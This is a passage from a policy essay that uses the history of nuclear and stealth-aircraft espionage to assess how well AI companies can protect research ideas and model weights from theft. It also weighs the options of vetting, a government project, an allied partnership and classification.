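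The reform assumed that the W88 information had leaked from a laboratory, but nobody had shown that it had. Investigators later turned to the Pentagon and its contractors, where a new agency inside the Energy Department could do nothing about leaks.

It also could not ensure that the people guarding the laboratories were reliable. The Congressional Research Service describes a retired FBI agent who had led the neutron bomb investigation and then worked in counterintelligence at Livermore. He resigned in April 2003, the day after the arrest of an FBI informant who was suspected of also helping China. The two had reportedly had a relationship. Livermore said it had no information that any of its secrets had leaked.

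In 2012, three peace activists, one of them an 82-year-old nun, cut through the fences at the Oak Ridge site that stores the country's weapons-grade uranium and reached the building itself. In 2014, a panel set up under an act of Congress concluded that the attempt to reform governance through the National Nuclear Security Administration had failed. The panel blamed unclear authority and excessive paperwork, among other problems. It recommended bringing the agency back under the energy secretary's direct control, but Congress kept the agency.

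### Does secrecy outlive its reasons?

Wellerstein argues that Restricted Data made sense, if at all, only in the conditions of 1946. The law's drafters did not think about private discoveries because the government controlled nearly the whole field. Private companies were working in it within a decade, but the category remained. He also sees little need for nuclear clearances and rules separate from the ordinary ones.

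Individual secrets have not lasted as long as the secrecy system. Officials originally planned never to declassify the idea of implosion, but according to Wellerstein, they released it in 1951 so that they could use it as evidence against the Rosenbergs.

The law has lasted partly because officials have avoided testing it. From 1964, the Atomic Energy Commission's staff drafted regulations to cover privately generated Restricted Data, but the Justice Department doubted that the law allowed this, and the commission never issued them. In 1979, the government obtained a court order to stop the magazine The Progressive from publishing an article on how hydrogen bombs work. It dropped the case after someone else published similar information, so no higher court ruled on the law. As late as 2001, the energy secretary classified privately developed information about separating isotopes with lasers.

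Secrecy also slowed useful work. In 1957, the patent lawyer Theodore Kenyon told Congress that outsiders did not dare publish an original thought on atomic energy. Teachers had to limit themselves to basic science and information they knew officials had released.

In 1980, the Energy Department defended the born-classified rule as a safeguard against the spread of nuclear weapons to other countries and to terrorists. This is a better reason than protecting an American monopoly that ended in 1949, because a country without the bomb may still benefit from a design that is useless to an advanced rival. In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) treat the Atomic Energy Act as a precedent for classifying AI research and suggest that it may have helped keep nuclear weapons from non-state groups. The difficulty of obtaining fissile material probably mattered more.

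The gas centrifuge is the best case for strict control. When American companies asked to work on it in 1960, officials worried that it might let countries enrich uranium cheaply in small, easily hidden plants. A. Q. Khan later proved them right. The Atomic Energy Commission brought the companies' research under its secrecy rules, and later in the decade four of the companies stopped their research at its request. But much of the progress that had made centrifuges attractive came from companies in Western Europe, and Khan stole his designs in the Netherlands.

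## Secrets that were kept, and what the cases can prove

The cases of A. Q. Khan, Klaus Fuchs and Su Bin can seem to show that a determined state always gets the secrets it wants. *The Manhattan Trap* makes a version of this argument about AI. Citing the Manhattan Project as an example, it argues that "perfect security is impossible" because people make mistakes, act on their convictions, and give in to bribes and threats. Any US project to build superintelligent AI therefore faces a dilemma, according to the paper. Rivals may keep pace with the project if they can spy on it, and may attack it if they can't.

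*Superintelligence Strategy* calls security against superpowers "implausible," and its argument rests on the researchers AI companies would lose rather than on the atomic spies. According to the paper, Chinese nationals make up a double-digit percentage of researchers at most American AI companies, and many of their colleagues would also struggle to get a security clearance. It recommends aiming instead for protection against well-funded terrorists and ideological insiders. Old spy cases are weak evidence against this argument, and the loss of Qian Xuesen to China suggests that the worry about driving out talent is reasonable.

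### Leaking, and leaking in time

The Manhattan Project shows that strict security failed in one case. *The Manhattan Trap* describes a dilemma that also requires a rival to keep pace through spying, which it can do only if it gets the important secrets early enough and in a form it can use. The Soviet Union had excellent sources from 1941 but still tested its first bomb four years after the United States, so it did not keep pace even in the paper's own example. The idea that made the hydrogen bomb work apparently never leaked, though Soviet designers found it themselves about three years later.

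A cautious government might answer that it doesn't need to know the odds of a leak, because if one leak would be a disaster, it shouldn't rely entirely on secrecy. That seems to us a sound rule for planning, but it would be just as sound if the Manhattan Project had never leaked. Estimating the odds requires counting cases, and many of the cases are missing.

### Why known cases mislead

The public usually learns of a theft because somebody got caught, confessed or defected. Oscar Seborer's spying at Los Alamos stayed out of public view for 74 years, and thefts that nobody ever detects can't be counted.

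Failed attempts also disappear from the public record. One exception is the case of Thomas Cavanagh, an engineer at the aircraft company Northrop, who tried in December 1984 to sell secrets about stealth bombers to two men he took for KGB officers. They were FBI agents, who had learned that he had contacted Soviet diplomatic missions. The FBI's *The Spy Who Struck Out* (2004) describes three meetings in eight days, ending with a payment of $25,000 and his arrest. He pleaded guilty in open court, as the Los Angeles Times' *Engineer Pleads Guilty to Espionage* reported, and received a life sentence. If the government had quietly moved him to a harmless job, as the Army did with its Berkeley suspects, nobody outside the government would know that he had tried.

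The table shows how much this can matter. It uses two invented histories, each with 100 serious attempts to steal a secret.

| | Thefts are famous | Thefts stay hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts that succeeded | 20 | 60 |
| Attempts that failed | 80 | 40 |
| Successes the public knows about | 10 (half) | 6 (a tenth) |
| Failures the public knows about | 8 (a tenth) | 20 (half) |
| True success rate | 20% | 60% |
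| Success rate among known cases | 56% | 23% |

A historian working from the known cases would think spying nearly three times as successful as it was in the first history, and less than half as successful as it was in the second. The general rule is:

known successes ÷ known failures = (true successes ÷ true failures) × (share of successes known ÷ share of failures known)

Nobody knows whether successes and failures in weapons espionage come to light equally often, and the balance has probably changed over time. If they don't, the missing cases bias the record. The FBI says the mid-1980s brought the most spies since the Second World War, with a dozen people charged in 1984 alone. More people may have been spying, or the FBI may have been catching a larger share of them.

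So a success rate is out of reach. It is still possible to compare well-documented cases and ask why some secrets held.

### What Germany and Japan missed

Germany, a main target of Manhattan Project secrecy, remained unaware of the project's work. In 1945 the British held ten German nuclear scientists at Farm Hall, a country house fitted with hidden microphones. Two days before the bombing of Hiroshima, Walther Gerlach, who had helped run the German research, said that he and his colleagues knew "absolutely nothing" about enemy work on uranium. On hearing about the bombing, the physicist Werner Heisenberg suggested that some American "dilettante" was bluffing.

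Wellerstein (2013), in *What did the Nazis know about the Manhattan Project?*, warns that several of the men barely spoke and that some may have suspected there were microphones. A list of questions from February 1945 is better evidence, because its author was not trying to impress anyone. German intelligence sent the list to an agent in the United States, unaware that the FBI controlled him. It included questions about where the Americans made heavy water and how their laboratories protected people from radiation, but none about uranium enrichment. Its author also seems not to have known about the huge graphite reactors at Hanford.

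The Americans also fed Germany false information. Stan Norris, a biographer of General Groves, describes one case in a comment on Wellerstein's article. In June 1944, after some German agents had been caught on arrival, security officers wanted to send Berlin a message saying that the United States was doing no atomic research. Groves thought a small academic effort would be easier to believe, so the message named a few people and universities that had nothing to do with the project.

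It is hard to give security most of the credit, though, because the Germans hardly looked. According to Physics Today's *The elusive truth of Farm Hall*, German officials and scientists believed their own research was ahead and nobody could develop nuclear weapons in time for the war. At Farm Hall, the German chemist Otto Hahn remarked on the silence in American journals that had tipped off Soviet physicists, but he apparently understood its meaning only in hindsight.

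Evidence about Japan is much thinner. Replying to a reader who had sent him an account of a Japanese documentary, Wellerstein notes its claim that Japanese intelligence had concluded by 1945 that the United States was not enriching uranium. According to that account, Japanese intelligence had noticed the odd behavior of the American bomber group training to drop the bomb.

Germany and the Soviet Union faced the same fences, censors and compartmentalization, but only the Soviet Union got spies inside the project. The comparison is imperfect because the Army's background checks paid special attention to people from Axis countries. Still, most of the difference seems to come from the spies each country could call on. The Soviet Union had admirers inside the project and couriers to meet them. Germany had driven out many of the physicists who might have helped it, and Fuchs, a refugee from the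 Nazis, was very unlikely to have worked for them.

The secret also had to last only about three years. After August 1945 it no longer mattered whether Germany or Japan knew.

### The F-117

The F-117, an American stealth attack aircraft, had to stay secret for longer, and from a rival that was paying attention. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Black Jet* dates the decision to build it to December 1978 and its first flight to June 1981. The Pentagon did not acknowledge the aircraft until November 1988, five years after the first squadron was ready for combat.

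About 2,500 people worked at the F-117's base at Tonopah, in the Nevada desert. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Secret Doings at Tonopah* (1993) describes how passenger jets flew most of them in on Monday mornings and out on Friday afternoons. Pilots had to accept the job before they learned what it was, and they trained on the A-7, an older attack aircraft that also served as their cover story. For five years, the wife of Al Whitley, the first operational pilot to fly the F-117, knew only that he left on Mondays and that she must not ask where he went. The two were watching television together when the news showed a picture of the plane.

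By then, parts of the secret were already public. The defense secretary had confirmed in 1980 that stealth technology existed. In July 1986 an F-117 crashed near Bakersfield, California, and the Washington Post soon reported that about 50 stealth aircraft were operational, roughly double the true number. Another newspaper described the base. After two more crashes, one of an F-117 and one of an A-7 from the same unit, the Pentagon decided that hiding the whole program was no longer worth the money.

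The Air Force kept the details of the F-117 secret more successfully than its existence. In 1990 it withheld the aircraft's refueling data even from the tanker crews who refueled F-117s on their way to the Persian Gulf. F-117s then flew 1,300 missions against Iraq without a loss.

The Soviet Union had good reason to want those details. Westwick (2021), in *Lessons from Stealth for Emerging Technologies*, finds that Soviet military theorists saw some of the implications of stealth before the Americans did. But the Soviets seem to have been short of information. The National Interest's *Desperate for Intel, the Soviets Carefully Read One Western Reporter* describes their interest in the aviation journalist Bill Sweetman's published work. It adds that Russia's first stealth fighter prototype appeared 26 years after the F-117 entered service.

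That gap is weak evidence of good security. The Soviet Union collapsed in the meantime, and Westwick stresses how hard stealth aircraft are to manufacture, even from blueprints. No theft of the F-117's design before 1988 is publicly known, but an undetected one would leave the same public record. The FBI took a long time to arrest Noshir Gowadia, an engineer who had worked on the B-2 stealth bomber's propulsion and left Northrop in 1986. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, the FBI accused him of passing stealth secrets to three foreign governments.

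### A leak inside a police state

Heavy policing in the Soviet Union did not stop Adolf Tolkachev, a radar designer at a military research institute in Moscow, from becoming one of the CIA's best sources. In January 1977 he approached the CIA's Moscow chief at a gas station and handed him a note, which the CIA ignored because it feared a KGB trap. *Tolkachev, A Worthy Successor to Penkovsky* (Royden, 2003), a history based on CIA files, describes repeated approaches over more than a year before anyone answered. In March 1978 Tolkachev wrote that he would give up if this attempt failed too. If the CIA had stayed cautious a little longer, it would have lost him as a source, and nobody would have heard of his attempts.

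The two sides first met in person on New Year's Day 1979. Tolkachev then carried secret documents home under his coat at lunchtime, photographed them while his family was out, and took them back. That December the institute began making staff leave their building passes at the library when they borrowed secret papers. He could no longer take the papers out of the building, so he photographed them in the men's toilet. The institute dropped the rule two months later because the women who made up most of its staff had complained that they could not go shopping at lunch. In June 1980 he delivered almost 200 rolls of film, his largest haul.

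Stricter rules came back, and by the end of 1982 they had cut his output sharply. At a meeting in April 1984 he handed over 96 frames, plus some notes and diagrams. Security reduced the leak without stopping it, an effect that is easy to miss if we ask only whether security is perfect.

The institute's investigators never caught Tolkachev. In 1983 they asked for a list of everyone with access to a radar secret he had just passed on, so he burned his spy equipment and waited before he resumed spying. The KGB most likely learned about him from Edward Lee Howard, a CIA officer who had been briefed on the case and then fired. It had arrested Tolkachev by June 1985 and executed him the next year.

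American military officials said that his information had saved them up to five years of research, though they and the CIA had some interest in praising an expensive operation. The Air Force also reversed its plans for a fighter's electronics because of what he supplied, which is more convincing evidence. *America's Soviet Sweetheart* (Murphy, 2015), a review of David Hoffman's book on the case, also describes the intelligence as immensely valuable. Some of it covered weapons that were not yet in service, so it came in time to be useful.

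Tolkachev called himself "a dissident at heart." The Soviet state whose secrets he passed to the CIA had executed his wife's mother in 1938 and sent her father to a labor camp, and he told the agency that this was a key reason for his spying.

### What predicts a leak

The number of people near a secret is a poor guide to whether it will leak. Germany learned almost nothing about the Manhattan Project, which employed more than 100,000 people. Tolkachev spied from an office he shared with 24 other people. It matters more whether anyone with broad access wants to help the other side. Fuchs, Khan, Cavanagh and Tolkachev all offered their services. Tolkachev and Howard both had grievances against the governments they betrayed, and the CIA knew about Howard's.

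A volunteer also needs someone to receive the material. Cavanagh reached the FBI instead of the KGB, Tolkachev waited more than a year for an answer, and Germany's agent with a radio was working for the Americans. A rival that has experienced officers in place and is willing to risk being fooled is therefore much more dangerous than one that is only interested in the material.

Secrets that can be explained briefly are harder to keep than those that require a lot of detail. The Pentagon kept the stealth teams at Lockheed and Northrop strictly apart, but Westwick found one exception. Officials who liked a Lockheed proposal for a flying wing dropped hints about it to Northrop, which later used the idea for the B-2. The officials could convey the concept through hints, but not the finished design.

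A secret is also more likely to leak the longer it must be kept. Suppose it has a 10 percent chance of leaking each year. It then has a 27 percent chance of leaking within three years and a 65 percent chance within ten. The 10 percent is invented, and real risks rise and fall, but a secret that must last only until a war ends is easier to keep than one that must protect a weapon for its whole service life.

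Some leaks come too late to do much harm. When an F-117 came down in Serbia in 1999 and its parts reached other countries, the first squadron had been operational for more than fifteen years. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Two Decades of Stealth*, the Lockheed Martin engineer John Somerlot says he wishes it had not happened, but that the real advantage lay in systems integration.

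## How private AI companies differ from government weapons programs

Nearly every organization that lost secrets in these cases was a government or a company doing sensitive work for one. Groves could open mail, have a suspect drafted and persuade editors to withhold stories. An AI company has none of these powers, and it makes money by letting strangers use its most valuable product.

The table gives rough judgments of how each difference affects a thief's chances of success, compared with stealing from a weapons program. Research ideas and model weights have separate columns because some differences matter a lot for one and hardly at all for the other.

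| Difference from a weapons program | Stealing research ideas | Stealing model weights |
|---|---|---|
| No power to classify, weaker punishments | Easier | Slightly easier |
| No government clearances | Easier | Easier |
| Ordinary offices and free travel | Easier | Little effect if weights stay in guarded data centers |
| Many foreign-born staff | Probably easier, but excluding them is costly | Depends on who has access |
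| Frequent job changes | Much easier | Little effect |
| Outside investors | Slightly easier | Slightly easier |
| Commercial suppliers | Easier | Easier |
| Products sold to the public | Slightly easier | Easier |

### Law, vetting and workplaces

The United States has no equivalent of Restricted Data for AI. Companies rely on contracts and trade-secret law, which protects only information that its owner has taken reasonable steps to keep secret. Stealing a trade secret to benefit a foreign government can still bring up to 15 years in prison per count, while the worst nuclear offenses can bring a life sentence. Classification deters less than these penalties suggest, because a trial may expose more secrets. Mark and Scher note that, for this reason, agencies often handle leaks through internal discipline.

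A company can check an applicant's references and criminal record, but it cannot search intelligence files. CNAS (2025), a Washington research center, finds that AI expertise is concentrated in a few companies that lack national security expertise. Government clearances would help to a limited extent. A proper background check would probably have kept David Greenglass out of Los Alamos, but Thomas Cavanagh and Edward Lee Howard turned to the Soviets only after their employers had trusted them with secrets.

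AI researchers work in city offices, live where they like and travel abroad. But their employers have an advantage over Groves, because most AI work passes through computers that the company owns and can monitor. Groves had to place an agent behind a hotel desk to watch people. After Edward Snowden's leaks, the NSA began requiring two authorized people to approve high-risk tasks and began watching its staff for unusual behavior. Anne Neuberger, then the agency's chief risk officer, described the changes to AI Frontiers. A company can copy both measures without new legal power.

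### Staff, money and customers

By one count, nearly half of top AI researchers took their first degree in China. This gives Chinese intelligence more people to approach, but the count doesn't measure how many would agree to spy. Theodore Hall, Greenglass and Oscar Seborer, who spied on the Manhattan Project for the Soviet Union, were all born in the United States. Witnesses before a House committee in June disagreed about how to respond to Chinese economic espionage, and some cautioned against broad anti-China measures (Magnier, 2026, *US hearing warns Chinese economic espionage now targets AI*). The case of Qian Xuesen supports their caution, because he left the United States for China in 1955 after being accused of communist sympathies, and then helped build China's missile program.

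Job mobility is probably the biggest difference when it comes to keeping ideas secret. A physicist who left Los Alamos in 1944 had no other American laboratory where he could design a bomb. An AI researcher can join a rival across town, and California law voids most agreements not to work for a competitor. Even researchers who take no files will take tacit knowledge with them. As ideas spread among American companies, a foreign intelligence service can seek the same secret at several of them and only has to get into the least secure.

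Groves's superiors could pay for the bomb by confiding in a few members of Congress. AI companies have to persuade investors by telling them something about what the research can do. Investors probably matter more for their effect on a company's priorities than for what they are told, since security strong enough to stop a state is expensive and brings in little revenue. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), which drew on more than 20 experts, recommends public money for protections that companies cannot justify commercially. Three of its authors work for Irregular, a firm that sells security testing to AI companies and could profit from some of the recommendations, as the paper discloses. The argument for public money is still sound, because a company would bear the whole cost of security while much of the harm from a theft would fall on other people.

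The Manhattan Project split its orders among suppliers to hide what the orders were for. AI companies buy chips, cloud computing and office software from firms with many other customers. An attacker could tamper with equipment before it arrives or break in through a supplier's software, a weakness that the F-35's contractors also had.

Selling access to a model has no parallel in the weapons cases. According to Sella Nevo, who led RAND's 2024 study of how to secure weights, nobody has a reliable way to connect an AI system to the internet and be sure that outsiders cannot extract sensitive information from it, including the weights. Nevo contrasts this with encryption, where decades of trial and error have shown that someone can use a key 100 million times without revealing it. Researchers have recovered parts of an OpenAI model by sending it queries. Customers can also use a model's answers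 to train a rival model, which is called distillation.

### RAND's security levels

RAND's scale sorts defenses by the attackers they should stop. SL1 is meant to stop amateurs, SL2 professionals looking for easy targets, and SL3 criminal syndicates and insiders. SL4 should withstand ordinary operations by the leading state hacking agencies, and SL5 should withstand their top-priority operations. Such an agency may have more than 1,000 people, including hackers, spy recruiters and specialists who can learn about a model from a building's power use. It may spend years on one target.

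In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) wrote that no company had reached security level 3 (SL3). That judgment is now more than two years old, but if it was right, companies were at least three levels short of what they would have needed at the time to defend against a determined China.

Nevo says the SL5 proposal is "very, very far" from turning an AI company into Los Alamos, with everyone working in sealed rooms without phones. Most of a company's work does not require direct access to the full weights of its best model, so the strictest rules need to cover only the small groups with that access, who would still dislike the isolation.

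Limiting strict controls to a small share of the staff is a good answer to the worry that strong security must drive most of them away. It also avoids the Manhattan Project's mistake of spreading its investigators over everyone. It works best for model weights, because a company can keep a file in one place and limit who may read it. Dozens of researchers may need to know a new training method to use it, so guarding algorithmic secrets as strictly would require controls on a much larger share of the staff.

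### The 2026 record

On 21 July 2026, former officials told the House Intelligence Committee that American agencies were not doing enough to protect AI companies. Frank Cilluffo, a former White House homeland security official, said that China's intelligence service would now be looking at the companies building the most advanced models. H.R. McMaster, a former national security adviser, said that counterintelligence had "lagged way behind," partly because resources had shifted to fighting terrorism after 2001. Defense One's *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress* (2026) reports that the White House had told agencies to help protect advanced AI but had not set up a dedicated counterintelligence framework like the one it had created for quantum technology.

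Three cases from 2026 show what has gone wrong better than the hearing, which was about what China might do. None of the three is known to have involved model weights.

Of these cases, only that of Linwei Ding, a former Google software engineer, has ended in a conviction. OODA Loop's *Insider threats are AI developers next hurdle* describes his 2024 indictment for stealing AI secrets and sharing them with two Chinese companies. In January 2026, a federal jury in San Francisco convicted him of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade-secret theft. The files he stole described the chips and software that run Google's AI data centers. They were more like the stolen C-17 files than a finished AI model, since a rival would have needed its own engineers and chips to benefit from them.

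Around 30 September, OpenAI staff found a recording device plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room, according to the Justice Department's account as summarized in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Employee Charged Over Hidden Recording Device* (2026). Somebody had hidden the device in toilet paper about two days earlier, and its contents were encrypted. Prosecutors say that cameras showed an engineer near the room, which he had no authority to enter, and that security staff later found a similar device in a bag with his wallet. The FBI arrested him on 9 October.

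Officials believe an OpenAI employee arrested for allegedly hiding a recording device in a meeting room wanted to capture sensitive conversations about the company's technology, according to ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026). He is charged with illegal recording, not spying for a government. He has pleaded not guilty (RIA Novosti's *Подозреваемый в прослушке офиса OpenAI в США не признает себя виновным* (2026)). OpenAI saw no sign that anyone had accessed its weights, TechSpot's *OpenAI employee arrested for allegedly hiding recording device in executive meeting room* (2026) reported. A microphone might have recorded an idea short enough to explain in a meeting, but it could not have captured the weights.

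Cathedral, an outside security startup, said that its AI agents had entered Anthropic's business systems through third-party software in under 12 hours. They reached meeting notes, pay and job-offer details, and internal messages. According to AiSeek's *Internal system access path found in under 12 hours* (2026), Anthropic said it had detected some of the activity before Cathedral reported it and had closed off the access that day. The company confirmed that the intruders had seen some customer contact and account details, but not source code, weights or customers' conversations. Abdullahi's *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems in 12 Hours, Report Says* (2026) reports that Anthropic accused Cathedral of overstating the risk and breaking its rules for outside testers, while Cathedral said it had followed research standards.

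Salary records could help a foreign intelligence service decide whom to approach, even though they are not algorithmic secrets. The intrusion suggests that Anthropic kept its weights separate from its office systems, as Nevo recommends. It does not show how well those weights would withstand an attack aimed at them.

OpenAI found the device within days, whereas officials took years to identify most of the atomic spies. Cameras and access records probably help, but a hidden device is easier to find than a copied file. A thief who copies model weights leaves the originals in place, so the lack of known thefts is only weak evidence that nobody has stolen any.

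### Tailored vetting

The most modest proposal is to vet key staff. Gekker and colleagues recommend personnel checks designed for access to sensitive AI, and also that governments share classified intelligence about threats. Their list of the ten most important areas for AI security does not include vetting, but two of its entries would protect model weights with special hardware, which would reduce how much a company has to trust its staff.

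A full government clearance can take months or years, and investigators might be unable to complete one for many researchers from China. The Constitution mainly restrains governments, so a company that checks its own staff raises few constitutional questions. A federal rule that excluded people for their beliefs or associations would be easier to challenge. People with clearances also usually accept lifelong limits on what they can publish about secret work, which could make it harder for them to warn the public about a dangerous model. These are good reasons to keep the vetted group small, which Nevo's approach would allow.

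### A government-run project

In *IV. The Project*, part of *Situational Awareness*, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner argues that a startup cannot withstand all-out espionage, and that only government involvement offers "even a hope" of defending superintelligent AI. He is right that companies lack the intelligence and legal powers of a state. But government control did not keep Klaus Fuchs out of Los Alamos, and a single project would gather the most valuable secrets in one place.

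The president probably could not take over the companies without authority from Congress. In 1952, the Supreme Court stopped President Truman from running steel mills without it. The government would also have difficulty hiring. The policy researcher Dean Ball told AI Frontiers that top engineers ordered to live in rural North Dakota would "go work at a startup" instead. The Washington Examiner's *We need an Operation Warp Speed for AI* describes a forecasting exercise whose participants judged a new Manhattan Project infeasible, because AI talent is dispersed and private companies already lead. They favored making the government a security partner.

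*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* accepts that a national project could centralize safeguards and limit the spread of dangerous AI, but rates the project's risks of war, loss of control of AI and lasting authoritarian rule as high. Because its preferred policy is an international halt, the paper was unlikely to favor a race. Still, secrecy would make these dangers harder for outsiders to notice.

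If AI work moved into existing weapons laboratories, an intruder looking for commercial AI secrets there could also learn about capabilities close to nuclear work, as CSIS's *A Security Perspective on U.S. National Labs’ AI Partnerships* warns. In January 2026, eleven Republican senators asked the energy secretary to remove thousands of Chinese nationals from the department's laboratories to protect the Genesis Mission, a government AI program (The Washington Times (2026)). A government project would therefore probably face stronger pressure to exclude foreign researchers than a company does.

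In September 2026, Gibbons argued that nuclear analogies were steering AI policy off course and that the Manhattan Project framing was one part of the comparison that needed more scrutiny. Gibbons finds the analogy useful as a warning about power, because the head of a company can decide to release a dangerous model much as a president can decide alone to launch nuclear weapons. But much of the harm from AI would come later, when people misuse models already on sale. Gibbons wants the government to have time and space to deal with such threats. A project modelled on Groves's Manhattan Project, which put speed ahead of security, seems a poor way to provide that, and guarding a model's weights would not stop a paying customer from misusing it.

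Others argue that the analogy misrepresents AI's origins and uses. The historian Adam Tooze, in Caixin's *不，人工智能竞赛不是当代的“曼哈顿计划”* (2026), calls it sanitized because AI grew out of the commercial logic behind search engines and advertising, not out of a state program. An article in Lawfare argues that the Manhattan Project framing has led people to believe that advanced AI will be a "wonder weapon." It predicts that AI will instead be a general-purpose technology, and that the country that applies it best will gain most. If so, security that keeps a model away from its users would reduce those gains, a tradeoff that bomb designers never had to consider.

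### An allied partnership

Belfield proposes that the United States and its allies join with companies to train the most advanced models together at highly secure facilities. They would start with a pilot project and later add the remaining ones. Members would get access to scarce chips. Belfield thinks this would be more legitimate and less open to misuse than a project run by one country or by large technology companies, but accepts that building such institutions could take years or decades.

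A partnership with allies could recruit from more countries than an American project, and its members could check one another, which answers part of the objection about openness. It would not solve the problem of Chinese talent. Allies would also have to agree on how to vet people. The Quebec Agreement failed to settle this, so the Americans had to accept Fuchs on Britain's word. The Constitution would still apply if the American government tried to stop its own citizens from publishing research.

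### Classifying AI research

A company can keep its own research secret without anyone's permission. Classification would add criminal penalties and cover universities and companies that want to publish. Mark and Scher, who support classification, find that no agency has the authority to impose it, so Congress would have to grant that authority clearly.

The First Amendment is a larger obstacle. A government order that stops someone from publishing is a prior restraint, which courts presume unconstitutional. To justify one on national security grounds, the government must show that publication would surely cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable" damage. The judge in the Progressive case accepted that argument about the hydrogen bomb, but the ruling set no binding precedent. Mark and Scher wrote in 2025 that AI had not yet demonstrated comparable destructive power, and that no clear precedent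 allowed a prior restraint based on speculative risks.

One legal argument is that courts would protect algorithms as speech, because people write, read and discuss them, but probably not weights, which are numbers that instruct a machine. The argument rests partly on a 1990s case about an encryption program, which does not bind other courts. If the argument is right, the government could restrict the release of weights fairly easily but would struggle to classify research ideas, the part of AI that most resembles what the atomic spies stole.

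Classification would also be slow. Under ordinary procedures, two White House reviews of up to 90 days each and a public comment period of 30 to 60 days could take 240 days, not counting the time to write the rule. Some AI ideas stay valuable for only weeks. Congress could exempt the agency from these steps, and existing exceptions for military matters might apply, but officials would still have to recognize an important idea before it spread.

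If AI methods were classified, foreign researchers without clearances could not work on them, and other researchers might leave because they wanted to publish. The public would also lose information. Toner (2026), an AI policy researcher, testified to the Senate in April that concerns about protecting intellectual property must not become an excuse for withholding information about AI's risks. A classification law could exempt safety findings, but a finding that explains how a model fails may also reveal how it works.

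## Whether stolen AI would give a lasting advantage

Defending AI secrets against a state would require companies to spend money and lose some talent and openness, so it matters how much a thief would gain from stealing them. A stolen bomb design stayed useful for years, but AI models go out of date much faster and rivals are closer behind. Since 2023, every model at the top of Epoch AI's capabilities index, which combines scores from many tests, has come from the United States. Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average and by 14 at most. A Chinese company that stole the best American model could therefore usually have matched it fairly soon without the theft.

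### Weights

A thief with enough chips can use stolen weights almost immediately, and gets more from them than a paying customer gets from an online service. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert explains in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* that distillation in its original technical form is impossible through an online service, because the service does not show users the necessary information. Someone with the weights would have that information, so a stolen model could help train the thief's own models even after better models became available.

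Building a better model is much harder. A file of weights does not contain the training data or the methods, just as Tupolev's engineers could not learn how to make the materials from the B-29s that landed in the Soviet Union. *Distillation Ain't What It Used To Be* (2026), by Beren, who works at the AI developer Zyphra, attributes the real jumps in capability to reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a model practices on problems whose answers a computer can check. A thief would have the trained model but not the problems, and would need its own problems to train the next one.

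Stolen weights also stop giving an advantage once a free model is as good. Epoch AI reported in May 2026 that the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, had lagged the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. In hacking and other cyber skills, the lag was six to seven months in October, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. But the true lag may be longer. *How far behind are open models?* compares public tests with private ones and finds that the public tests understate the lag by almost a factor of two.

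A thief's actions in those months can still have lasting effects. A state that used a stolen model to break into foreign networks and copy files would keep those files after the model became obsolete.

### Methods and people

Algorithmic secrets take longer to use than a stolen model. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) points out that even a company that instantly understood a rival's innovations would have to train a new model with them, which might take three months, while the rival kept advancing. But a spy can steal the methods before the model they help produce exists.

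Rivals often work out methods without spying. A small team of academics nearly reproduced AlphaFold 2, an AI system that predicts protein shapes, within seven months of its release, although little information about it was public.

Experienced staff bring tacit knowledge. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* stresses one kind that a spy cannot easily copy, research taste, which is the ability to tell which problems are worth working on. Professors seem to have much more of it than new doctoral students, but the essay leaves open whether the best researchers at the leading AI company have a similar advantage over those at the next best company. If they don't, a rival that hires one of the leader's researchers gains mostly knowledge of methods.

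The essay suggests that spies might move people from the leader to a laggard, but notes that the Soviet Union did not fully trust George Koval or Oscar Seborer after they arrived. An AI company can avoid much of this distrust by hiring openly. Epoch AI doubts that hiring favors the laggards, because researchers move in both directions and the richest companies pay more. Junior researchers earn around $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, and between $100,000 and $200,000 at DeepSeek, a leading Chinese developer. A new employee's knowledge of particular methods may soon be out of date, but judgment lasts longer, as Qian Xuesen's career in China suggests.

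*Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* predicts that money will motivate more AI spies than it did atomic spies, because stealing from a private company usually carries lighter penalties. It also lists nationalism and the belief that software should be open to everyone as motives. A thief who held that belief might publish the weights, which would help the leader's rivals but give none of them an advantage over the others.

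### Ideas and scale

The essay, written in 2021, argues that spying will matter more if the scaling hypothesis is false. This is the hypothesis that existing techniques will eventually produce transformative AI if developers make their models large enough. If it is true, the leader's advantage would lie mostly in chips and the willingness to spend, which a spy cannot steal, and AI would probably have no equivalent of the implosion design. If progress depends on abstract insights instead, a spy could pass on a decisive one in a few pages. Even if scaling is enough, according to the essay, spies could usefully steal engineering details and data-processing methods.

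Progress since then has depended on both. In September 2024, OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Epoch AI finds that the top score on its index has since risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. Reasoning clearly contributed to the faster progress, but it doesn't explain all of it, because companies were also adding computing power.

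Rivals don't seem to have needed spies to copy the approach behind OpenAI's o1. Several released reasoning models of their own within months, and Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek's R1 took about a tenth of o1's training computation, though its figure for o1 is speculative. By releasing o1, OpenAI had shown that the approach worked, much as Hiroshima had shown that an atomic bomb was possible. Outsiders can't rule out that some rivals had inside help. Still, the case suggests that the essay's prediction needs a further condition, since a valuable idea is a good target for spies mainly while its owner can keep rivals from guessing it.

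Ideas are also hard to separate from computing power. Developers need a lot of it to test ideas, and Epoch AI notes that OpenAI and Google, which had plenty, developed both modern language models and reasoning models. Some innovations, including the transformer, save more computation as training runs get larger, so a thief with few chips would benefit less from them.

The essay also predicted that if governments restricted trade in chips, the ability to solve physical engineering problems might again separate the leading country from its competitors. That prediction looks good now. The United States has since restricted China's access to advanced chips, so a spy who learned how to manufacture better ones might help China more than one who learned a new training method.

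### A theft with dates

Just as a bomb needs both a design and fissile material, a new AI model needs both methods (ready on date A) and computing power (available on date C). It then takes time to train:

model date = the later of A and C, plus training time

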